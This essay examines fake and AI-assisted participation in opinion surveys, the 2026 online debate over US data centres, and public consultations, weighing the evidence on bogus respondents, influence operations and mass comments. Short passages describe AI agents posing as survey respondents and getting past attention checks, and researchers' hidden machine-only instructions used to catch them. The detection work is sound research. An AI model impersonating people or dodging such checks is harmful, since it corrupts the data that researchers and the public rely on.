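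Survey responses that seem to come from bots often come from people. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Litman and colleagues showed pictures to Mechanical Turk workers with a record of poor answers and asked them to name the objects. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, 96% used the Indian word. The researchers then interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found that they were real people, many of whom spoke little English. On social networks, people exchanged tips for getting into surveys and traded worker accounts. Litman's company sells protection against such respondents, but the vocabulary results are hard to explain by software alone.

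Random recruitment keeps most of these people out. Kennedy and colleagues estimated that bogus respondents made up 4 to 7% of opt-in polls, but only about 1% of two panels recruited by post.

False answers can also create an apparent trend. A widely reported survey appeared to show that church attendance in Britain was rising, but its publishers later withdrew it. The Quantum Record's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, presents the case as a warning about bogus respondents, survey farms and AI-generated answers, but does not establish how much each contributed.

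### Real people with a chatbot open

Other respondents are real people who let a chatbot answer some of the questions. Estimates of their share range from 1% to nearly half because the studies count different things.

In a survey of about 800 Prolific members, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third said they had used a language model at least occasionally on open-ended questions. Westwood cites 34.3% as the share who reported using AI. This is the share of respondents, not of answers, so it includes someone who used a chatbot in one survey out of a hundred. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports that 73% of about 1,200 Prolific members said they did not use AI, and the rest said they used it for minor language revisions.

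*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports the highest figure. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have copied the question into a translator or pasted an answer drafted in another window, so the 45% is closer to an upper limit for that page than an estimate for surveys in general.

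The best evidence comes from chat logs. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), 408 Prolific members who used ChatGPT at least weekly shared their ChatGPT histories and their records of completed surveys. The researchers matched the times of 712,930 submissions with the chats and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. It had in 7,100 submissions, or 1%. Although 68% of the members had made at least one assisted submission, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the total.

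The 1% figure did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026. The true figure could be higher, because this one covers only ChatGPT and three quarters of the members also used another AI service at least monthly. People who planned to cheat might also have been reluctant to share the evidence, although members who refused to provide their survey records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. People who never use ChatGPT would lower the average for Prolific as a whole. The language model's judgements agreed fairly well with one researcher's on 100 submissions.

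More than half of the assisted submissions included a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or preference. About half involved multiple-choice questions, ratings or other fixed formats, which Prolific's detector for AI-written answers does not cover. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions. They paid in all 60 cases where the instructions had expressly forbidden AI and they had made a payment decision.

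How chatbot use changes a study's results depends on what the chatbot answers. According to Sehgal and colleagues, when one in ten participants used AI in the simulation in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, the measured effect of an experiment shrank from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. That is the drop expected if the AI-assisted answers don't respond to the experiment at all, since nine tenths of 0.40 is 0.36. Westwood's program, by contrast, exaggerated the effect.

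### Polls about AI

In polls about AI, using a chatbot to answer can be correlated with the opinion the poll measures. Zhang and colleagues ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the others. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the team removed the flagged respondents, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person average.

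The flagged respondents made up 41% of the Mechanical Turk sample. The rest averaged 1.22, so by the contamination formula the flagged respondents must have averaged about 3.9 to produce the overall 2.33. Including them raised the result by about 1.1 points, nearly doubling it. This is the clearest published case of suspected AI answers changing a finding about AI.

Removing respondents whose answers look machine-made may introduce its own error. People who use chatbots to answer surveys probably do think it acceptable, and that is a real opinion. Sehgal and colleagues found that respondents were about twice as likely to use AI assistance with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use. Pollsters who remove these respondents will therefore lose some of AI's heaviest users, who presumably like it more than average. That would hardly matter on most subjects, but in a poll about AI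 it could make the public look more hostile to the technology than it is.

The well-known polls on AI differ in how easily false respondents can get in. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by post. The news agency AP and NORC use the AmeriSpeak panel, for which NORC picks households at random from a national list. NORC says its staff have met half of the members in person and spoken with another quarter by phone. Quinnipiac University calls random telephone numbers. A program can hardly sign itself up for any of these polls, although a member of an online panel could still paste in a chatbot's answers. Ipsos recruits one American panel by post, but its international surveys on AI rely largely on online panels that people join themselves, which makes them the most exposed of these polls to false respondents.

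The questions differ as well, so comparing the answers directly is unreliable. Pew asks Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI, or equally both. In June 2025, 50% were more concerned and 10% more excited. Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products that use AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. In 2024 and 2025, about half agreed with each statement. Ipsos's higher share for excitement doesn't show that its respondents are fake, because people who feel both ways can agree with both statements, and many of the countries are in Asia, where attitudes to AI are warmer.

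False respondents would nevertheless affect the two formats differently. Mercer notes that bogus respondents tend to answer yes whatever the subject, so when a poll asks about excitement and nervousness in separate statements, they raise both figures. If the true figures were 35% excited and 60% nervous, and 6% of respondents agreed with everything, the poll would show about 39% and 62%. The gap would narrow from 25 points to 23.5, making the country look more divided than it is. Pew's question instead asks respondents to choose one of three answers. If 6% of a sample chose at random, true figures of 50% concerned and 10% excited would appear as 49% and 11.4%.

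Random errors on this scale would not change the main result, since concern would still outweigh excitement by more than four to one. They distort estimates of small groups and answers about use more. If 10% of adults used AI agents and 6% of a sample said yes to everything, the poll would report 15.4%, about one and a half times the true figure. In a 2023 Pew comparison, opt-in estimates for young and Hispanic adults were also nearly twice as far off, on average, as those for all adults. If an opt-in poll finds unusual enthusiasm for AI among young people, researchers should check the result against a random sample before trying to explain it.

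Real members of paid panels also differ from the general public. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific members in July 2026, and about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. In early 2025, 34% of the adults in Pew's randomly recruited panel had ever used it. Much of the gap must reflect growth in the year and a half between the surveys, and most of the Prolific members were British. Still, people who do small online jobs for money probably tried chatbots earlier than most people, and testing for bots will not correct for that.

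### Remedies and what they cost

Adding questions that catch bad respondents is the cheapest defence, but it works worst against programs. In Prolific's test, attention checks caught 32% of the agents and wrongly failed 14% of the people. Visual illusions designed to confuse AI caught every agent, but 29% of the people failed them too. In a poll of 1,000 with 10 agents, they would remove all 10 and about 287 people. NORC warns that strict screening tends to remove people with little digital experience or a poor connection. Their views on AI may differ from everyone else's.

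Monitoring how a respondent interacts with the survey page works better for now. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by combining such tests with hidden instructions that only a machine would read. They advise researchers to vary the tests, because the only agent that beat them was built by someone who knew them in advance. The usefulness of secrecy helps explain why Prolific keeps its tool closed, but buyers then have to trust the company's accuracy figures.

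Survey companies can also check who their panel members are. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) proposes verifying identity through phone numbers, public records and location. Verasight's panel did comparatively well in Zhang's audit, though 8.6% still failed. Westwood points out that identity checks raise privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive subjects, and don't guarantee that the verified person answers the survey. Matching respondents to public records can also exclude valid ones. When Mercer compared opt-in respondents with voter files, dropping those without a match increased the error because many of them were valid.

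Tracking members across surveys looks more promising for people who use chatbots. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, removing the 5% of members who relied on ChatGPT most often would have cut the assisted share from 1% to 0.4%. A company would first have to identify these members, and their answers have so far passed as readily as anyone else's. Refusing to pay respondents who use AI when the rules forbid it would at least give them a reason to comply, but it would occasionally deny payment to someone who did nothing wrong.

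Better panels cost more per person but can cost less per usable answer. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Bradley (2026) puts the cost of one respondent who meets a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell other companies' respondents. Bradley runs Prolific, a panel of the first kind, and the figures come from the company's own study. The ratio depends heavily on the threshold, since a strict one rejects most of the cheap respondents.

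Random samples address the problem at its source, but they require printed invitations, phone calls or visits, so a pollster cannot get one overnight from a website. SSRS describes a compromise in which a pollster runs a small random sample alongside a large opt-in one and uses machine learning to find the opt-in records that don't fit. For a recurring poll on AI, putting even a few of the same questions to a random sample would show roughly how far off the cheaper series is. But a random sample of 500 people has a margin of error of more than 4 points either way, so it would reveal a gap like the one on the Holocaust question but not the 1 or 2 points that false answers typically add to a result near 50%.

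## Fake accounts in the argument over data centres

Pollsters have a list of the people who answered, but nobody has such a list for an argument on social media. In 2026, Americans disagreed about how much of the online argument over data centres was real. AI companies need these warehouses of computers to train and run their systems, and opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and lost farmland. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since February and March, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. Twice that year, a technology company announced that it had caught accounts, probably run from China, posting against data centres.

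### What OpenAI and X disclosed

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), released on June 10, describes a group of ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. They asked for short English comments written as if by Americans of various backgrounds, and for comic strips about a "capacity auction", in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in future. They took the facts for the strips from a real regional newspaper. OpenAI found the results on X, where accounts it judged probably inauthentic had posted them with links to genuine news stories.

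OpenAI had good evidence of who was behind the posts. The users had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which discussed how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It did not publish the number of accounts or posts. It also could not see anything the operators wrote with other companies' models, and it noted that China's strategy for such operations favours Chinese models that the operators run themselves.

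On August 27, X announced that it had found a bot farm, a large set of accounts under common control, with about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X said 200 of these had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" (Engadget, *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*). It showed a few sample posts, and at least two of the images had already appeared in OpenAI's report, according to TechSpot (2026). An analyst who recorded X's and OpenAI's findings as separate campaigns would probably be counting the same campaign twice.

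Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, looked for the posts in data his university keeps from accounts that X has suspended. He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's samples. The table compares his results, reported in The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, with the two companies' disclosures.

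| | OpenAI, June | X, August | Linvill, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts posting on the subject | Not given | 200 | At least 59 |
| Posts | Not given | Not given | 90 with the hashtag |
| Dates of the posts | Past winter | Not given | January |
| Operator | Probably a private Chinese company | "Suspected Chinese" | Not examined |
| Engagement | Little or none | Not given | None |

OpenAI and X would both benefit if the public distrusted opponents of data centres. OpenAI is developing data centres, and Elon Musk, who owns X, also owns AI businesses that depend on them. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a big technology company with a "vested interest". But OpenAI's finding that hardly anybody noticed the posts is easier to believe because it doesn't help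 the company's case. X is harder to defend on this point because it has the view counts and could have published them.

### Who saw the posts

OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the network's own activity. It gave the often-cited "Category One" rating, for activity that stays on one platform and does not spread, to a second campaign in the same report, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The campaign about data centres used several platforms, so the rating does not fit it exactly. OpenAI concluded that neither campaign had gained much authentic engagement.

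Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said no real people had seen the posts. His search could only find accounts that X had suspended, and he thinks X probably suspended them before they could attract followers. Any account that escaped suspension would have had longer to build an audience and would be missing from his data. He also found only 59 accounts, while X counted 200. His figures are slightly inconsistent, since 59 accounts posting two or three times each would have produced at least 118 posts. Some of those posts presumably did not use the hashtag.

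A wider search makes a large hidden campaign less likely. In June, Dina Sadek, an analyst at the social media analytics company Graphika, gave a statement for WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. Graphika had by then tracked opposition to data centres for a year on platforms including Facebook, Bluesky and TikTok. With two exceptions, it had seen no organised or large-scale campaigns that it could trace to a foreign actor. One exception was a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that commented on many social issues and occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that posted AI-generated images against data centres and may have existed only to make money.

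Pages of this second kind did find an audience. 404 Media found hundreds with names like "Life in Texas" and "History of Wisconsin". A typical image showed a protest message that a farmer had supposedly mowed into a field, with the scenery changed for each state. Many of the images had thousands of likes. "According to FB, every farmer in every state has done this," one reader commented. Another page's post, which had 56 likes, told the true story of a woman who refused $26 million for her family's farm, but set it in Alabama instead of Kentucky to please fans of an Alabama football team.

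These pages probably follow public opinion more than they lead it, since their owners earn money by posting what people already like. When a view becomes more popular, spammers produce more posts in its favour, so counting posts will exaggerate the rise in support. Mercer suspected a similar effect from bogus survey respondents who claim to have voted for whoever won.

### Two hundred accounts out of 200,000

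The 200 accounts that X found working on this subject make up 0.1% of the bot farm. That percentage does not measure how much of the argument was fake, because the other 199,800 accounts were not, as far as anyone knows, taking part in it. If X had found the same 200 accounts in a farm of 200, the figure would have been 100% and the argument would have been just as fake.

Calculating the contamination share *c* requires the total number of posts about data centres, which neither company published. But Linvill's data allow a rough calculation. If all 200 accounts posted three times before X suspended them, they wrote 600 posts. That would be 6% of a debate with 10,000 posts, or 0.06% of one with a million.

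If real users were evenly split and every fake post was against data centres, the error *c*(*r* − *p*) would be *c* × 0.5. For a count of posts to show 61% against, an error of 11 points, fakes would have to make up 22% of all posts. The 600 fake posts would reach that share only if the entire debate had about 2,700 posts. The real debate was surely far larger, so the 200 accounts can hardly have changed its overall balance. A narrower measure would be much more vulnerable, since someone following the hashtag "capacityauction" in January might have seen little except the campaign.

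A simple count of posts gives one with no readers the same weight as one with a million, so a campaign that persuades no voters can still distort an analyst's figures. Weighting posts by likes would have removed the Chinese accounts from the figures, but it would have given the mowed fields more influence.

The OECD's monitor made a different mistake with the same announcement. Its entry, *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), describes the posts as misinformation and cites harm to communities. The accounts lied about who was behind them, but X had not called any of their claims false. The price in the capacity auction had hit its legal cap, and many of the posts linked to accurate local news about it.

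### The search for a foreign hand

The theory that China was behind the opposition is older than both disclosures. In mid-May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes cryptocurrency, alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists with Chinese backing were working together against data centres. Its evidence included Chinese state media stories about rising energy costs, but WIRED notes that American outlets had also covered those costs many times. Several of the American groups the institute named denied receiving Chinese money.

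The investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary, who was developing a huge data centre in Utah, went further. He said it was an "irrefutable fact" that local opponents were taking money from the Chinese Communist Party. He accused the nonprofit Alliance for Better Utah, among others. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade (Michigan Public, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). According to the group, O'Leary had spoken of millions. He later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its size. By the summer, 60% of Utah voters opposed the project and 26% supported it, according to a poll in Deseret News (2026).

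On June 4, three senior Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, John Joyce and Bob Latta, wrote to the FBI and White House advisers asking for a briefing by June 18 on foreign campaigns against American AI. OpenAI published its report six days later, so they could not have relied on it. E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* describes their evidence as funding relationships, overlapping messages and ideological alignment. The overlapping messages prove very little, because OpenAI's report shows that the Chinese operators took their material from American newspapers, and people who read the same stories about power prices will also sound alike.

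Senator Tom Cotton responded to OpenAI's report the day it came out by asking the Justice Department to investigate, though he also acknowledged that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters the same day that the debate had existed before the operation and that he saw no sign the operators had succeeded.

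Coverage of X's announcement mostly repeated the larger of its two numbers. Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* opened with "a staggering 200,000 inauthentic accounts". Even Axios put a headline about China secretly fuelling Americans' rage above an article that called the opposition "very real". Readers who remembered only the 200,000 would have overestimated the number of relevant accounts a thousandfold.

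Renée DiResta helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed networks that platforms had taken down. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she argues that China is exploiting a grievance Americans already had, and that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. She compares this case with October 2022, when Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the midterm elections. The networks had written 705,864 tweets, and 84% of them got no likes. The most successful one drew 31,303 engagements. Researchers could learn this only because they had the data, and X released no such dataset this time. DiResta has a stake in the matter, because her observatory closed under political pressure and she wants this kind of research back. She also notes that some people on the left made the same mistake after 2016, when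 they blamed "Russian bots" for views that Americans really held.

Timing also counts against the Chinese explanation. The posts Linvill found date from a few days in January, while opposition in the Pennsylvania survey rose 12 points between late winter and August. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had just turned against new data centres, said he had done so after listening to constituents and that China had nothing to do with it. Linvill does not rule out that China quietly pays some influencers, but he sees no need for it because he thinks the people talking about data centres have real opinions of their own.

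### The votes of November 3

Unlike hashtag counts, US local election results do not include bots. According to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on November 3, 2026, and sided against the industry in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, which is not the same as voting for a data centre. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion site, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

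Other counts differ slightly. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports nearly 40 measures, with 77% of voters overall rejecting the developments. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that a tracking website listed 33 restrictions as passed or leading late on election night, when votes were still being counted.

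The Pennsylvania survey's 61% is a better guide to the views of Americans in general than the 77%. More than half the measures began as citizen initiatives, so most votes took place where opponents had already organised, and Ohio alone held 21 of the 41. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community, but people who vote in midterm elections differ from those who stay at home.

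The ballots are a better test of the claim that the opposition was fake. The industry's opponents could win only by turning out more real voters than its supporters did, and they won 40 of the 41 votes. The results don't show what persuaded those voters. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters cited electricity costs and local control, among other things. Electricity costs were also the Chinese accounts' main theme, but voters get an electricity bill every month, and there is no sign that they saw the accounts' cartoons.

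### Paid campaigns on the other side

The industry's supporters have also tried to look more numerous than they are, and some of the evidence for this is stronger than any of the evidence against Utah's activists. It centres on Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. An offshoot, Build American AI, runs policy adverts.

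According to Obsolete, Build American AI offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote its message about the dangers of Chinese AI, and she wrote about the campaign for WIRED in May. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes her report that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. Her account is first-hand evidence of paid opinion, but it does not show how many influencers accepted or how many people watched.

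The evidence for fake accounts is weaker. In *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents*, Jackson and Totoni (2026) report that Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who writes the newsletter Model Republic, allege that Build American AI runs several fake accounts on X. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* adds that such accounts pushed "false-flag" calls for violence, meant to look as if the other side had made them. If so, a monitor would have recorded posts funded by AI's supporters as hostility to AI. But the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against big technology companies, so its summary warrants the same caution as OpenAI's view of China.

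Johnston also found that Think Big, another group linked to Leading the Future, seemed to get much of its engagement from fake accounts posing as OnlyFans performers. Somebody may have bought that engagement, or spam accounts may have attached themselves to popular posts.

Acutus, a news site that launched in December 2025, often repeats Leading the Future's arguments. Model Republic (2026) concluded that the site almost certainly has no real reporters, after an interview request arrived from a "Michael Chen" whom nobody could trace and a text detector classified his email as fully AI-generated. Acutus is linked to the super PAC only indirectly, through a public relations executive who shared the site's articles and whose firm has a client run by a co-founder of Leading the Future. Like the Chinese cartoons, Acutus had little success. X users had shared its articles only four times, according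 to Tom's Hardware.

Larger sums go into campaigns that use no fake accounts. Build American AI spent over half a million dollars on advertisements that collected the contact details of 500,000 to 1,000,000 supporters, or roughly 50 cents to a dollar a name. The supporters may well be real, but the size of the list depends mostly on the advertising budget. The Data Center Coalition, an industry lobby, is behind a family of groups, including Virginia Connects and Texas Connects, that share website templates and an advertising ID. The coalition's president openly describes their work as educating communities about the benefits of data centres. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates against Leading the Future and does not have to disclose its donors.

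The hardest case to classify is a set of posts attacking a Florida bill to regulate large data centres. Five conservative influencers published seven of them within about 27 hours, starting on February 22. They warned of higher costs in all seven posts and of job losses in six, and two of the posts had almost the same wording and ended with the same emojis. Johnston, in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, suspects that a public relations firm called Influenceable was behind the posts, because four of the five influencers had joined earlier campaigns that he links to it. He concedes that he has no proof of payment. The bill still passed its first committee by 24 votes to 1.

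The five influencers' accounts had about 6.2 million followers in total, counting people once for each account they follow, while the Chinese accounts that Linvill found had no engagement. But real people appear to run all five accounts, so a bot detector should classify them as human and X would have no reason to include them in a takedown. If somebody did pay the influencers, only a contract or an invoice would reveal it.

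## Public consultations and mass-produced comments

Most people who comment on a government proposal give a name, so the agency can ask them whether they really sent the comment. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, tried this after an email campaign against one of its proposals, but hardly anyone answered.

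### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The agency wanted manufacturers to sell more electric heat pumps and fewer gas furnaces and water heaters. Its plan would have charged them a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 or $100, and aimed for heat pumps to reach 90% of sales by 2036. The agency estimated that cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. In June 2025 its board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency had received more than 20,000 emails against the plan, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

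The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertised an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview with Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, describes the method. CiviClick guaranteed its results and asked more than half a million people from its own database of "advocates" to email the board. When the agency amended the rules halfway through, the campaign started again, and Klink says the second round produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total was 20,000, the first round produced about 5,000 emails and the second about 15,000, and some people may have written in both rounds.

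Klink did not tell reporters who paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the plan.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick. Despite the headline, the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger has since told both the newspaper and Takemura that it used none, though CiviClick does offer clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the plan, doubts Clevinger's denial. No published evidence settles the matter. Clevinger had boasted of personalised messages instead of form letters, but simple software can produce these without AI by combining stock sentences.

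Agency staff noticed that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own staff had written, and that several messages seemingly from different people had the same CiviClick address. The shared address could have an innocent explanation, because a platform that sends emails for its users may send them all from one account.

### Five replies

The agency wrote to 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

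Suppose for a moment that the five were a random sample, and let *s* be the share of all senders who would deny writing. The probability of at least three denials in five replies is

10*s*³(1 − *s*)² + 5*s*⁴(1 − *s*) + *s*⁵.

The probability of three or more denials is 2.7% if *s* is 15%, and the probability of three or fewer is 2.3% if *s* is 95%. By the usual statistical standard, the result is compatible with any value of *s* from about 15% to 95%, or between 3,000 and 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

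But the five chose to reply, so they were not a random sample. People who learn that a stranger has used their name have more reason to answer than people who remember sending the email. The same result could have occurred if only 17 of the 172 had not written, and 3 of those 17 and 2 of the other 155 replied. The true share would then be 10%, which is below the range. Some of the three may have clicked a button in a campaign message and forgotten about it. The estimate could also be too low. If a campaign attached a real person's name to an invented email address, the agency's question would never have reached that person.

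Without assumptions about the people who did not respond, the share among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. The agency called its check inconclusive. The agency could learn much more by drawing 100 names at random and phoning or visiting those people until nearly all had answered, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points.

The uncertainty disappeared as the story spread. Supporters of a California bill on AI and public participation, including associations of cities and counties, wrote that "many" people had denied signing the emails, though only three had, and that the consultant had used AI tools to generate them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, quotes their letter at length.

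Similar complaints elsewhere make it more likely that some of the names were false. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails that CiviClick had sent in favour of a gas pipeline, and the people named as senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied writing letters, sent through a different platform called Speak4, that opposed a rule on gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 such letters for the Bay Area Council, a business group. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and the council did not say how it had used the money. DeSmog, which published the story, campaigns against the fossil fuel industry. A letter that a company sends on someone's behalf is not necessarily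 a forgery, so the 85 letters should be counted separately from the ten denials.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the Southern California vote. One changed vote would have produced a tie. But about 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, they came from at most 4% of the people CiviClick had approached, whom it had picked from a list of likely supporters of its campaign. Like an opt-in poll, the campaign could not show how common opposition was among 17 million residents.

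### Two dockets with almost no AI text

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used Pangram's text detector to check all 144 comments in two recent Federal Communications Commission (FCC) dockets, the public files of comments on a proposal. One docket concerned the replacement of old telephone networks and the other satellite rules. The detector classed 131 comments as fully human, two as fully AI-generated and 11 as containing some AI-generated text. The institute states at the top of the post that Claude wrote it.

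One of the 11 was a filing by the Brazilian satellite company Embratel, which Pangram scored in 17 overlapping segments. The first seven, on matters such as foreign ownership and the company's position, scored 4% or less. Most of the later ones, which proposed changes to technical rules, scored above 50%. The institute interprets this to mean that lawyers wrote the core and used a language model for the routine parts. That is plausible, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

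This result is compatible with the suspicions in California, partly because the dockets were so different. Companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations wrote most of the FCC comments and signed them with their own names. A commenter would gain little by adding a thousand short emails to a technical argument about satellites. The institute notes that flooding is more likely where the number of comments can simulate popular support.

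The two checks also tested different things, because a detector estimates whether AI wrote a text and the agency asked the named people whether they had sent it. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, a perfect detector would flag none of the 20,000 emails, even if most of the names on them were false. Conversely, everyone behind the Embratel filing would presumably confirm that they sent it.

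### False names before ChatGPT

The largest known case of false names in a consultation occurred in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. The FCC had proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received almost 22 million comments by the deadline and 3 million afterwards. About 6% were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second.

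New York's attorney general later found that 9.3 million comments came in under false identities, more than 7 million of them from one submitter. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article that gives these figures, distinguishes three things that the 2017 docket combined: large numbers of similar comments, comments under a false name, and comments generated by software. It concludes that none of the three amounted to a crisis for federal rulemaking, and it reports no known widespread harm to particular rules. The article predates ChatGPT, but its main reason, that federal agencies are not supposed to count comments as votes, still applies.

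### Reasons and head counts

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must consider every relevant point in the comments, but it does not have to change the rule. When the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, issues a final rule, it summarises the comments and explains which arguments persuaded it. If it does this properly, 10,000 copies of one argument carry no more weight than a single copy. False comments then waste the agency's time but don't change the result. They are more dangerous when they contain invented facts, such as a made-up account of what a rule would cost a small business, because an agency may rely on them as evidence.

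*Tax Regulations* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined how the IRS handles public comments. Ten randomly chosen tax proposals since 2017 received between 0 and 11,050 comments each, and four of them received five or fewer. Two other proposals from 2023, on digital assets and a tax credit for clean hydrogen, received 44,821 and 29,989 comments.

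IRS officials said interest groups had given their members templates for the hydrogen comments. On digital assets, some commenters said they had used AI, and others complained that AI-written submissions were "spamming" the docket. GAO confirmed that the docket contained both kinds of comment but did not estimate how many comments AI had written. The IRS told GAO that it has no way to identify AI-written comments.

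The IRS has software that groups near-identical comments, but it works less well when a language model has varied the wording. The agency has used it for only about five proposals. Officials said they must consider every unique comment, whoever or whatever wrote it, and that the volume of comments had not substantially delayed either rule. GAO recommended a policy on mass and AI-assisted comments. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, disagreed, saying its existing guidelines are deliberately flexible.

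The Southern California board's members are elected or appointed, and many hold other local offices, so they have more reason than tax officials to treat 20,000 emails as the views of 20,000 voters. Washington State goes further and publishes a count of the people who register a position on a bill. Anyone can register online as "pro" or "con" before a hearing. According to KVI (2026), a Seattle radio station, the site asks for personal details but does not verify them, and users tick a box to confirm they are not a bot.

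In February 2026, before a hearing on Washington's proposed income tax on people earning over $1 million a year, more than 100,000 names appeared as "con" and fewer than 10,000 as "pro" or "other" (KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington’s proposed millionaire’s tax look unpopular* (2026)). GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reports that one of the "con" names was that of Senator Victoria Hunt, a sponsor of the bill. Invest in Washington Now's *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations*, a press release from a group that backs the tax, reports more than 100 confirmed false entries.

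The committee's chair, April Berg, said an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates, according to the Everett Post. A headline in FOX 13 Seattle's article *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* called them "fake". A duplicate can be a forgery, but it can also result from one person clicking twice or two people having the same name.

Even if every duplicate and the entry it copied were false "con" entries, removing all 38,000 would still leave at least 62,000 "con" entries against fewer than 10,000 "pro" entries, a margin of six to one. For the true balance to be even, about nine in ten "con" entries would have to be false. *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative*, a post on the personal blog Unmitigated Risk, looked instead for names that appeared only in unusual overnight bursts. These accounted for about 3% of the "con" entries and 8% of the "pro" entries,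 and without them the margin was about ten to one. Overnight timing is a weak test, but like the rougher calculation, it leaves a large "con" majority.

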